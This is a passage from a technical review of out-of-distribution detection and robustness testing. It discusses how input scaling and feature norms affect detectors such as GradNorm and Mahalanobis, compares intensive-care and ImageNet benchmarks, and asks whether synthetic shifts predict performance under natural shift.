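The two-sided tolerance matters because density models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Glow, a normalising flow, assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs even when trained only on the photographs. The table shows the share of new batches that the test flagged, using Glow as the density model. On ordinary data, the test flagged about 1% or 2% of batches.

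| Training data | New data | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

A standard t-test on the average log-likelihoods did about as well. For example, it flagged 67% of the batches of ten letters. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking whether the average is either too high or too low, instead of assuming that unfamiliar images have low likelihood.

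The typicality test fails when the new data have likelihoods similar to those of the training data. A different density model, PixelCNN, gave clothing and letters almost the same likelihoods, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches at every batch size in the table. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a norm check on Glow's internal representation, which Glow models as a standard Gaussian. The check flagged batches whose representations lay too far from the shell of radius √d. When Glow was trained on images of clothing, the check flagged at least 96% of the batches of letters but none of the batches of digits. The norm therefore did not reliably detect shift even in a space where it should be informative.

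### Feature norm

The feature norm is the length of the activation vector f(x) in a late layer, and it need not increase with the input norm. An all-white image has the largest input norm the valid range allows, but it may activate the network only weakly because it contains no edges or textures.

Many image detectors rely on unfamiliar images having smaller feature norms. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives a reason. Each logit is the product of a weight vector and the feature vector, so training can reduce the loss on familiar images by lengthening their feature vectors, while nothing lengthens those of unseen images. The paper's detector uses the norm of the activations in one block of the network, but the paper also notes that unrecognisable images can produce strong activations. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace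 projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) uses the feature norm as one of several scores and describes any single score as unsuitable for datasets with very many classes.

Scaling up an input can make these detectors less likely to flag it. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, activations eventually grow in proportion to α unless the units that feed them switch off. The scaled image then has an unusually large feature norm, which these detectors score as more familiar.

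GradNorm, a detector that Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed, shows how the assumption can enter by a less obvious route. It measures how strongly the last layer's weights would need to change to make the prediction uniform, and it flags images for which this gradient is small. They showed that the score equals UV/C with the usual softmax, where C is the number of classes and

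U = Σ_i |f_i|, V = Σ_j |1 − C·p_j|.

U is the feature norm, here the sum of absolute activations instead of the square root of the summed squares. V measures how far the predicted probabilities p_j are from uniform. It is zero for a uniform prediction and reaches its maximum, 2(C − 1), when the network is certain of one class. If scaling up an image makes its activations grow and the network's confidence approach 100%, V approaches its maximum while U keeps growing, so the score increases without limit. GradNorm then ranks every sufficiently scaled image as more familiar than all the originals. Even without scaling, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that GradNorm and softmax confidence could do worse than chance on intensive-care records from another dataset, while distance-based scores did better.

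Detectors that use the logits have the same weakness. The energy score is −log Σ_j exp(z_j), and a larger magnitude is usually taken as a sign of ID data. With logits of 4 and 1, the magnitude is 4.05. If scaling the input multiplies both logits by ten, the magnitude rises to 40, and by this rule the image looks much more like ID data.

Regmi (2026), in *AdaSCALE*, describes a recent family of detectors that sharpen the energy score by multiplying the activations or logits by a factor of their own,

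r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the largest activations).

If the tester's α multiplies every activation equally, it cancels from r, so the correction can't offset the growing logits. AdaSCALE makes r smaller for images that look unfamiliar, based partly on how much their largest activations change when it slightly alters a few pixels. But r can't fall below 1, because the largest activations are part of the total, so the adjustment can reduce the amplification of the logits but can't reverse their growth.

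Another limit applies to the claim in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) that OOD images cluster around one point in feature space. The claim covers only samples "with bounded norms", and an input scaled up far enough will exceed any such bound.

### Natural images with large feature norms

The assumption about small feature norms is also doubtful for natural images. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined networks trained on ImageNet and found that photographs of objects outside its classes often had larger feature norms than ImageNet photographs. Synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, tended to have smaller ones. A detector that flags inputs with small norms may therefore do well on noise and badly on new objects.

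They then multiplied the feature vectors of the OOD photographs by a factor, leaving those of the ID photographs unchanged. The network was SwinV2, an image transformer, and the detector used the Mahalanobis distance. At a factor of 2, the detector flagged every OOD photograph. At about 0.5 and below, it classified them all as ID, even at zero, where their feature vectors are all identical. This detector treats large feature vectors as OOD, the opposite of GradNorm, but like a Gaussian density, it fails to detect OOD data scaled close to zero.

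The experiment scaled the features rather than the images. SwinV2 contains layer normalisation, so doubling an image's pixel values would not simply double its features. The result suggests that, in a network whose features grow with the input, a distance detector would detect images scaled up and miss images scaled down.

To address this, Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its norm before computing the distance. They tested the change on a set of photographs used to test ImageNet models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. The share of OOD images that SwinV2's detector accepted fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Averaged over 44 networks and five OOD datasets, the share fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it fell for 41 of the networks. The change also helped with plain colours and noise. SwinV2's detector had accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 synthetic test sets,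 and after the change it accepted fewer than 10% in every set.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) also reports better far-OOD detection after dividing features by their norm. The reason given is that, without this step, a perfect picture of a cat could count as OOD because its feature norm is unusually large.

Dividing features by their norm can hide the scaling of an image. In a ReLU network with no biases or normalisation layers, f(αx) = αf(x). Dividing by the norm removes α, so Mahalanobis++ gives the scaled image the same score as the original, and its AUROC on scaled copies is exactly 0.5. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance grows when α is large, so it would catch those copies. A scaled test set would therefore rank the two detectors in the opposite order from Müller and Hein's benchmarks of natural photographs, where Mahalanobis++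 is usually better. Which ranking matters depends on whether the user is worried about new objects or faulty preprocessing, and a range check can catch much of the latter.

### Two controls for the effect of size

Testers can find out how much of a result comes from size by reporting the AUROC of a norm-only baseline next to those of the detectors. The baseline's OOD score is the absolute difference between the input's norm and the average training norm. If the baseline reaches 99% on a scaled test set, a detector that also reaches 99% has not been shown to detect anything beyond size, and a detector at 60% has missed a shift that can be detected from the norm alone. For tests that scale one feature, a range check on that feature is a better baseline.

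The baseline is useful on unscaled data too. Clothing usually covers more of a picture than a pen stroke does, so clothing images probably have larger norms than digits even at the correct scale. A detector could then separate the two sets partly by the amount of white in the picture rather than by what the picture shows.

A norm-matched test removes this clue. For each OOD input x, the tester picks a random ID input, takes its norm r, and replaces x with

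x′ = (r/‖x‖)x.

The OOD inputs now have the same distribution of norms as the ID inputs, so the norm-only baseline scores 0.5 apart from sampling error. Any detector score above that must come from something other than size. Matching may brighten a dim picture until some pixels exceed 1, which would give detectors another way to tell the two sets apart. The tester can avoid this by choosing a smaller r for that picture from the ID norms while keeping the overall distribution the same.

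Matching norms undoes the scaling in scaled copies of ordinary images and leaves almost nothing to detect, as it should. In raw pictures of clothing, it removes the factor of 255 but leaves the difference between clothing and digits. A record with one scaled feature is still easy to detect after matching, because almost its entire norm comes from that feature. If a patient's value of z = 1 becomes 1,000, for example, matching the record to an ordinary norm of 24.2 shrinks that feature to about 24 and all the others to about a fortieth of their original size.

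Both controls have counterparts for feature norms. Huang, Geng and Li tested U, the feature norm in GradNorm, alone on four sets of natural photographs. Its average AUROC was 74.7%, compared with 81.7% for V, the factor based on predicted probabilities, and 86.3% for the full score. The norm was therefore informative for those photographs, but less so than the predicted probabilities. Müller and Hein removed this information by dividing the features by their norm, which usually improved their detector. The two findings are compatible because a feature norm can help one score and distort another.

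However, a control on the features can't replace one on the inputs. If layer normalisation has removed most of the scaling, a detector may score 0.5 on features with ordinary norms, while a check on the original input's norm would score 1. Measuring the norm at both points shows whether the network removed the difference in size or the detector failed to use it.

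## Whether detectors that pass on scaled data catch realistic shift

Two studies of intensive-care records tested the same detectors on scaled features and on real groups of patients. Detectors that did well on scaled features usually also did well at detecting patients from a different database. Scores on scaled features predicted much less well whether a detector would pick up a change of patients within one database, such as younger patients or patients from another ward.

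### Held-out patients and a second database

In the scaling test by Ulmer and colleagues, the AUROC of most networks fell well below 0.5 as the scaling factor rose, whichever uncertainty measure the researchers used. Four models did not show this drop: an autoencoder, PPCA, an anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight.

Passing a test on scaled data can mean little. Bayes-by-Backprop did well on scaled records, but it predicted deaths in MIMIC-III with an AUROC of only 0.63, against 0.85 for an ordinary network. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it did well because it underfit the data. Versions of a network that have learned little may disagree about any record, including one with an absurd value.

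For the second test, they left a group of patients out of training and treated it as OOD. With help from medical professionals, they chose groups by age, sex, ethnicity, type of admission and diagnosis. In MIMIC-III, the models detected only the newborns. (It is unclear how newborns got into the data, since the paper says it kept only patients aged 18 or over.) The autoencoder and PPCA, which had passed the scaled test, also failed on the other groups, but less badly than the classifiers.

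A group can differ significantly from other patients on many features and still be hard to detect. Newborns differed on 70% of the features, more than any other group in MIMIC-III. Elective patients in eICU differed on 81%, yet Ulmer and colleagues use them as an example of a group that lies scattered among the rest. The percentage depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the differences. With 5,000 patients in one group and 20,000 in the other, a difference in means of a tenth of a standard deviation is more than six standard errors, so a t-test would certainly find it. But if the feature follows a bell curve, a detector using it to tell individual patients apart would have an AUROC of about 0.53.

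Missing a group matters most when the model's predictions for it are also bad. For emergency and urgent admissions in MIMIC-III, the networks predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, against 0.86 to 0.88 for elective ones, and their uncertainty flagged the emergency patients barely better than chance. Ulmer and colleagues warn that several patients would have to be treated before anyone noticed the problem. The example is somewhat extreme, because emergency and urgent patients made up 87% of the data. Leaving them out of training gave the networks few patients to learn from, which may explain part of the drop.

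The third test used each database as OOD data for models trained on the other. The autoencoder and PPCA did best in both directions. Bayes-by-Backprop and the anchored ensemble did fairly well when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, but not the other way round, so Ulmer and colleagues attributed their success to quirks of the training data. The two databases hardly overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of the records.

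Yet the ordinary networks predicted deaths in the other database with an AUROC of 0.87, slightly higher than on their own test patients. A detector that flagged every patient from the other database would have got a perfect detection score, but it would also have interrupted predictions that were as good as usual. Whether that counts as success depends on what the hospital wants the detector for.

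### Fifty-eight detectors on newer data

Azizmalayeri and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2023, using eICU and MIMIC-IV, a later version of MIMIC. They tested seven density models and attached 17 other detectors to each of three networks trained to predict death, for a total of 58 configurations. The networks were an ordinary multilayer network (MLP), a ResNet (which adds batch normalisation and connections that skip layers), and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data.

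The researchers used patients from the other database as far-OOD data. For near-OOD data, they split a single database. For example, they trained a model on patients over 70 and tested it on younger ones, and trained another on white patients and tested it on everyone else. In MIMIC-IV, they also trained on patients whose first ward was the cardiovascular intensive-care unit and tested on patients who started elsewhere.

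The tables give AUROCs in percent for eight of the combinations. The SHE detector compares an input's activations with stored patterns for each class.

| Trained on eICU | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Other database | Ethnicity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 80.5 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 96.5 | 55.1 | 50.0 |
| PPCA | 80.7 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 96.7 | 59.1 | 51.3 |
| Normalising flow | 70.2 | 82.1 | 87.7 | 100.0 | 61.1 | 49.7 |
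| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 74.4 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 96.9 | 58.4 | 51.6 |
| SHE, MLP | 62.5 | 77.8 | 89.8 | 61.5 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| Softmax, MLP | 40.5 | 27.1 | 14.2 | 51.2 | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| Softmax, ResNet | 49.4 | 35.1 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 51.3 | 47.1 |
| Softmax, transformer | 50.9 | 55.8 | 71.3 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 48.1 |

| Trained on MIMIC-IV | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Other database | First ward | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
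| Autoencoder | 76.4 | 83.9 | 86.6 | 99.8 | 79.4 | 56.8 |
| PPCA | 76.9 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 99.8 | 75.1 | 56.8 |
| Normalising flow | 53.8 | 65.0 | 75.7 | 87.4 | 31.8 | 51.6 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 72.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 99.7 | 74.0 | 55.4 |
| SHE, MLP | 62.3 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 93.9 | 56.7 | 49.6 |
| Softmax, MLP | 45.7 | 31.7 | 21.8 | 13.4 | 66.0 | 52.4 |
| Softmax, ResNet | 52.2 | 38.0 | 23.1 | 19.5 | 65.0 | 53.9 |
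| Softmax, transformer | 48.4 | 49.6 | 62.9 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 53.4 |

The autoencoder trained on eICU is the clearest case of a detector that passes on scaled data and fails on a real group. It scored 90% at a scaling factor of 1,000 and 96.5% on the other database, but 55.1% on ethnicity and exactly chance on age. Its FPR@95 was 17.5% for the other database and 94.3% for age, close to the 95% that random scores would give.

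The transformer's softmax confidence got better at detecting scaled records as the scaling factor rose, while the other two networks' softmax confidence got worse. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to the attention mechanism. Layer normalisation, which transformers usually contain, may also explain it, because it stops activations from growing with the input. In a toy example with two features, the transformer still became more confident as inputs moved away from the data in some directions.

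A detector's result on a near-OOD group can also depend on which group it trains on. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used African American patients in eICU as the training group, the autoencoder fell from 55.1% to 47.4%. The MLP's softmax confidence, which had failed worst on scaled records, rose from 47.1% to 56.8% and was now the better of the two by this measure. Each detector may give higher scores to some kinds of patient whatever it trained on. Swapping the groups would then turn a result slightly above 50% into one slightly below it, or the reverse, and neither result would show that the detector could identify unfamiliar patients. The swap was not exact, because the OOD group was everyone else in both cases.

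The age test raises a different doubt, because the paper lists age among its variables but does not specify whether age remained an input when the researchers split the data by it. If age was still an input, a rule that flagged every patient younger than the youngest in training would have separated the groups perfectly, and detectors scoring 50% missed a very simple difference. If age was removed, the younger patients' other measurements may have been much like those of the older patients, and perhaps no detector could have done well.

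### How far the two orderings agree

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank detectors. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The Spearman correlations below were calculated from the paper's published averages for all 58 combinations and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Realistic shift | Correlation with scores at × 10 | Correlation with scores at × 1,000 |
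|---|---|---|
| eICU: other database | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| eICU: ethnicity | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| eICU: age | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MIMIC-IV: other database | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| MIMIC-IV: first ward | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| MIMIC-IV: age | 0.39 | 0.18 |

In MIMIC-IV, the detectors' ranking on the scaled test nearly matched their ranking on patients from the other database, but it poorly predicted their ranking on the two patient groups. In eICU, the correlations were moderately high for every shift, including age. The correlation of 0.75 for age is of no practical use, however, because none of the detectors worked on that shift, where the best scored 51.7%.

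The 58 combinations are also far from independent. Several detectors are variants of softmax confidence whose scores often agree to within a tenth of a point, so the correlations largely reflect one contrast between detectors that use a network's confidence and those that measure distance or density. Someone who already knows to avoid confidence-based detectors still needs to choose among the rest. Among the 18 combinations in eICU that scored at least 80% at a factor of 1,000, the correlation was 0.58 for the other database and only 0.16 for ethnicity. Among the 15 such combinations in MIMIC-IV, it was 0.83 for the other database and 0.21 for the first ward.

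Some of the drop is expected, because narrowing the range of scores tends to lower any correlation. But a hospital would be choosing between these detectors, and the scaled test gave little help in choosing one to detect ordinary changes in patients. The normalising flow had the best score of all 58 on eICU patients' ethnicity, but only a middling score among the 18 when inputs were scaled by a factor of 1,000.

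### Whether a larger factor turns near-OOD into far-OOD

The results of Azizmalayeri and colleagues only partly support their suggestion that a larger scaling factor turns near-OOD records into far-OOD ones. If it did, a tester could cover both kinds of shift by changing the factor alone.

On this view, scores at a factor of 10 should be close to near-OOD scores. In MIMIC-IV, the autoencoder scored 76.4% at a factor of 10, which is close to its 79.4% on the first ward but well above its 56.8% on age. In eICU, it scored 80.5% at a factor of 10 but 55.1% and 50.0% on the two near-OOD groups, so these groups were much harder to detect than even the smallest scaling.

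In eICU, the score for the MLP's softmax confidence fell from 40.5% to 14.2% as the scaling factor rose to 1,000, moving away from the far-OOD score of 51.2% when it should have moved closer. Near-OOD data is also not harder to detect than far-OOD data for every detector. In MIMIC-IV, the transformer's softmax confidence did better on patients from other wards (77.6%) than on patients from the other database (66.1%).

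The correlations are just as mixed. As the scaling factor rises, results on the scaled test should correlate more with results on the far-OOD tests and less with those on the near-OOD tests. In MIMIC-IV, the correlation rose for the other database and fell for age, as expected, but it also rose for the first ward. In eICU, the only noticeable change was a small fall for ethnicity.

This is not surprising, because scaling pushes one value away from the values of all other patients, while a younger group differs in many small ways at once and mostly stays within the range of the training data. Scaling one value in an eighty-year-old's record cannot turn it into the record of a typical fifty-year-old, whatever the factor.

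Scores also seem to have a ceiling. No combination exceeded 91.5% even at a factor of 1,000, which ought to make the changed values obvious. Multiplying a feature leaves it unchanged when its value is zero, although Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that multiplication ensures a clear difference from the original data. As in the ventilator example, unchanged records lower the AUROC of even a perfect detector. If 17% of the records were unchanged, a perfect detector would score 91.5%, but imperfect detectors could also explain the ceiling.

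### Unit tests for image detectors

Image researchers have been more explicit about treating tests on synthetic data as a minimum requirement. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, a set of natural photographs, along with 17 sets of simple synthetic images called unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on each part of a program.

NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. The researchers checked every photograph to make sure it showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object, even in the background. They had found that earlier test sets were badly contaminated with such objects. In a sample of 400 images from one widely used set of places, 59.5% of those they could classify contained an ImageNet object. A good classifier recognises such an object with high confidence, which the benchmark counts as a failure to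 detect OOD data.

Each unit test has 400 images with the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet pictures. Some tests contain only black, white or grey images, and another has images of a single colour. Scaling can produce similar images, since a factor of zero makes an image black and a very large factor, with clipping, makes it nearly white.

The detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a unit test as failed if the detector then accepts more than 10% of its synthetic images, and reporting the number of failures, which should be zero. They keep these results out of the average for natural photographs because the synthetic images do not represent the variety of photographs a classifier may be given, and because an average can hide a serious fault. Accepting 20% of single-colour images might be very bad, but it would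 hardly change a mean over dozens of classes. Some detectors mostly passed the single-colour test but failed completely on black images.

The table compares four detectors on the same network, a ConvNeXt pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. It gives the percentage of OOD images each detector accepted, so lower is better. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the activations deviate from their usual directions. The cosine detector compares only the direction of the activation vector with each class average.

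| Detector | NINCO, mean | Black | White | Grey | Single colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 47.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViM | 41.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Cosine | 44.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ViM was the best of the four detectors on natural photographs, but it would have failed to flag any picture taken with the lens cap on. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same pattern across 26 networks. ViM, the Mahalanobis detector and its variant relative Mahalanobis each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the networks, while the two cosine-based detectors did so on seven. Yet relative Mahalanobis was among the most reliable detectors on NINCO.

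Detectors that passed the unit tests did not always do well on photographs. Those based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, did well on the unit tests without further training, but they wrongly accepted between 67% and 80% of the images in NINCO, depending on the version.

A detector can do well on both. The best result on NINCO, a mean of 27.5%, came from Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer that had trained on the larger ImageNet, and this combination passed every unit test with figures in the main results. But it still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seal pictures, which the network tended to classify as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Testing on black images could not have revealed either mistake. The gap resembles the one for Posterior Network, which scored perfectly on unscaled house numbers and 73% on ordinary ones.

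### Shift measured by degree

Dividing data into near-OOD and far-OOD tests a detector at only two levels of shift. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that any boundary between the two is arbitrary, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap. They instead built a benchmark that measures how far each image has shifted.

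They used CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors in the same space. By varying captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a dog", they learned a rotation of that space that puts content in one half of the vector and style in the other. For each image from the larger ImageNet, they measured the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour in ordinary ImageNet, separately for content and style. Eight levels of each distance gave 64 subsets, though a few were too small to use.

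This gives a scale of shift for real photographs, as the scaling factor does for multiplied ones. A second set, of generated images, covered 51 styles that are rare in ImageNet, such as stained glass and papercut. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each step up in content or style shift. Long and colleagues publish the size of each change, and the signs in the table come from the correlations they report.

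| Detector | Content, real images | Style, real images | Content, generated | Style, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

Larger changes in content made detection easier in both real and generated images. Larger changes in style made detection slightly harder for all four detectors in real images, but easier for three of them in generated images. For the Mahalanobis detector, style affected detection in generated images more than content did.

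Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style obscures what a picture shows, while a drastic one is so conspicuous that the detector reacts to the style itself. If so, results under an extreme synthetic shift can differ in direction as well as size from results under a milder natural one. Someone who tested the Mahalanobis detector only on generated images would expect it to catch changes of style, but it might miss them in ordinary photographs.

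The benchmark also has weaknesses. It uses CLIP to measure the size of each shift, so the levels depend on that model, and content and style shift tend to occur together in the real images. Generated images also contain traces that a detector might pick up regardless of style, so the reversal could come partly from the images being generated rather than from how far their style had shifted. All eight detectors in the study used the same older network, a ResNet-50.

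### Fault checks and rankings

Scaled tests are easiest to justify as a way to find faults in a detector, because the tester knows exactly which inputs changed. In other tests, an image meant to be out-of-distribution may have an ImageNet object in the background, or elective patients may not really differ from the rest. If a hospital's detector becomes less likely to flag a blood-glucose reading as the reading gets more implausible, it has a fault, however it does on other tests.

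The intensive-care data suggest that such a fault can also appear under real shift. In MIMIC-IV, 18 of the 58 combinations did worse than chance on patients from the other database. All 18 also did worse than chance at a scaling factor of 1,000, and only two others did, so a scaled test would have predicted these failures well. In eICU, 20 combinations did worse than chance at that factor. Most of them were at or above chance on the other database, but none scored above 70%.

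Failing the scaled test matters because it can be a symptom of a score that falls as inputs move away from the training data. The network's reaction to the absurd value doesn't matter in itself, since a range check would stop that value before it reached the network. But a range check wide enough for very sick patients might well let through most patients from the other database, whose data weren't scaled.

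A detector can be made to pass the scaling test, however, without getting better at catching realistic shift. An engineer could add a norm check to any of the 18 detectors and get a good score on inputs scaled by a factor of 1,000. The check would add useful protection against corrupted values, but the detector's score on a new patient with ordinary values would be as misleading as before. Testing the detector with and without the check would show whether the detector itself had improved.

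Using scaled tests to rank the detectors that pass them is harder to justify. In eICU, SHE on the MLP scored 89.8% at a factor of 1,000, about the same as PPCA at 89.7%, but on the other database SHE scored 61.5% and PPCA scored 96.7%. Relative Mahalanobis on the ResNet scored 78.7% at that factor but 45.8% on the other database, which is worse than chance.

Patient groups are a poor standard for judging the rankings if the groups barely differ. If younger and older patients have nearly the same measurements, every detector will score about 50%, and the order among them will be mostly noise, which the scaled test can't be expected to predict. This is a fair defense of the rankings for age in both databases, but not for the first ward in MIMIC-IV. Scores there ran from 31.8% to 79.7%, so there were real differences to predict, and the correlation across all 58 combinations was still only 0.34.

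The correlation of 0.95 for the other database in MIMIC-IV also gives scaled tests some support. A hospital that mainly worries about data from a very different source might reasonably use one to make a first selection of detectors. But that figure comes from one pair of databases, in one direction, and the other direction gave 0.74. Azizmalayeri and colleagues advise caution about applying their findings to other kinds of health records, since intensive care produces unusually detailed data.

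The pass-or-fail rule for black and white images would suit scaled records better than an average AUROC does. A tester could set the detector's threshold on ordinary patients' records, multiply one feature at a time by a factor that a real unit error would produce, and count the features for which the detector misses more than 10% of the corrupted records. If the detector missed errors in blood pH and oxygen saturation, for example, a hospital would know to add a check for those two.

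## Whether accuracy under synthetic shift predicts accuracy under natural shift

A detector can fail on shifted data whether or not the model stays accurate on it. In a ReLU network with no biases or normalisation layers, multiplying an image by 255 multiplies every logit by 255, so the predicted class doesn't change. The network is exactly as accurate on the scaled images as on the originals, but its confidence rises, which misleads a detector based on confidence. By contrast, the intensive-care networks that Ulmer and colleagues tested predicted deaths less well among emergency patients, and using their uncertainty to detect those patients worked barely better than chance.

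Accuracy under shift therefore needs its own tests. The question is whether a model that stays accurate under a synthetic shift, which a tester makes by transforming existing test data, also stays accurate under a natural one, which arises from how people collected new data. Most of the evidence comes from photographs with added blur, noise or brightness.

### Effective robustness

Comparing models by their accuracy under shift favours whichever was better to begin with. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which model A falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary data to 75% under shift, while model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is still one point ahead under shift, even though it lost 14 points and A lost 5.

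Effective robustness removes the head start. Taori and colleagues fit a line through many standard models, which had no special training for robustness, and measure how far another model f lies above or below it:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is a model's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and β(x) is the accuracy under shift that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. The line is fitted after converting each accuracy p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line.

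If a shift halved the odds of a correct answer for every standard model, each model's accuracy would fall by log 2 on the logit scale, so the line would have a slope of 1.

| Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary odds | Odds under shift | Predicted accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 42.9% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 1.17 | 53.8% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 81.8% |

Model A's effective robustness is 75 − 66.7, or +8.3 points, and model B's is 76 − 81.8, or −5.8 points. Real models scatter around the line, and the line's slope need not be 1.

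High effective robustness (ρ) isn't enough to make a training method useful. If a method lowered a model's standard accuracy from 90% to 70% and its accuracy under shift from 81.8% to 60%, its effective robustness would still rise from zero to +6.2 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a method produces, which here would be −21.8 points. They want both to be positive.

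### Two hundred classifiers on corrupted and natural photographs

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard networks, 86 with some change meant to make them robust, and 30 that had trained on much more data. The seven natural shifts used only unmodified images:

- ImageNetV2, a repeat of the process that produced ImageNet's own test set;
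- ObjectNet, photographs of objects in varied scenes;
- single frames from two collections of video, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust;
- the same two collections again, but counting a network as wrong if it misclassified any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames;
- ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Standard networks lay close to the line on most of these. The fit explained nearly all the variance on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and on the ImageNet-Vid frames, and 83% on the YTBB frames. ImageNet-A needed a bent line because networks weaker than the ResNet-50 used to select its images scored near chance, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones.

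The synthetic shifts included 38 corruptions, each averaged over five levels of severity, and adversarial attacks, which make tiny pixel changes calculated to cause errors. Performance on these shifts poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with correlations of 0.24 for average performance on the corruptions and −0.05 for the attacks. One ResNet-50, trained with two methods of distorting images, DeepAugment and AugMix, averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, about 16 points more than an ordinary ResNet-50 (42.1%). Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only about 0.3 points higher (−0.08 against −0.36).

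The correlation is low partly because the networks differed so little on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness there ranged only from about −1.4 to +2.1 points, and with 10,000 test photographs, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about half a point. (Some of that error is common to all the networks, because they were tested on the same photographs.) No test could have predicted such small differences very well. But the corruption tests were still poor predictors, because they showed large differences between networks that were nearly equal on new photographs.

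Corruption tests better predicted robustness to other natural shifts. Average effective robustness on corruptions correlated at 0.60 with effective robustness on the ImageNet-Vid frames. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix also had an effective robustness of about 10 points on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. The correlation between results on corruptions and on ImageNet-R was 0.35 overall, but 0.76 among networks with robustness training other than adversarial training.

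Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, shows why relative robustness matters. On neighbouring frames from ImageNet-Vid, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate under that shift than the plain ResNet-50. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. For example, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million photographs had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

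### Brightness and contrast

Scaling an image changes both its brightness and its contrast, so the brightness and contrast corruptions are the most similar to it in the study. The table gives the correlation between effective robustness on each synthetic shift and on each natural one, excluding the standard networks used to define the line. "Saved" corruptions come from a public set of JPEG files, and "direct" ones go straight from the researchers' code to the network.

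| Synthetic shift | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid frames | YTBB frames | ImageNet-Vid neighbours | YTBB neighbours | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, saved | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Brightness, direct | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Contrast, saved | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| Contrast, direct | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.61 | −0.50 | 0.14 |
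| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.12 |

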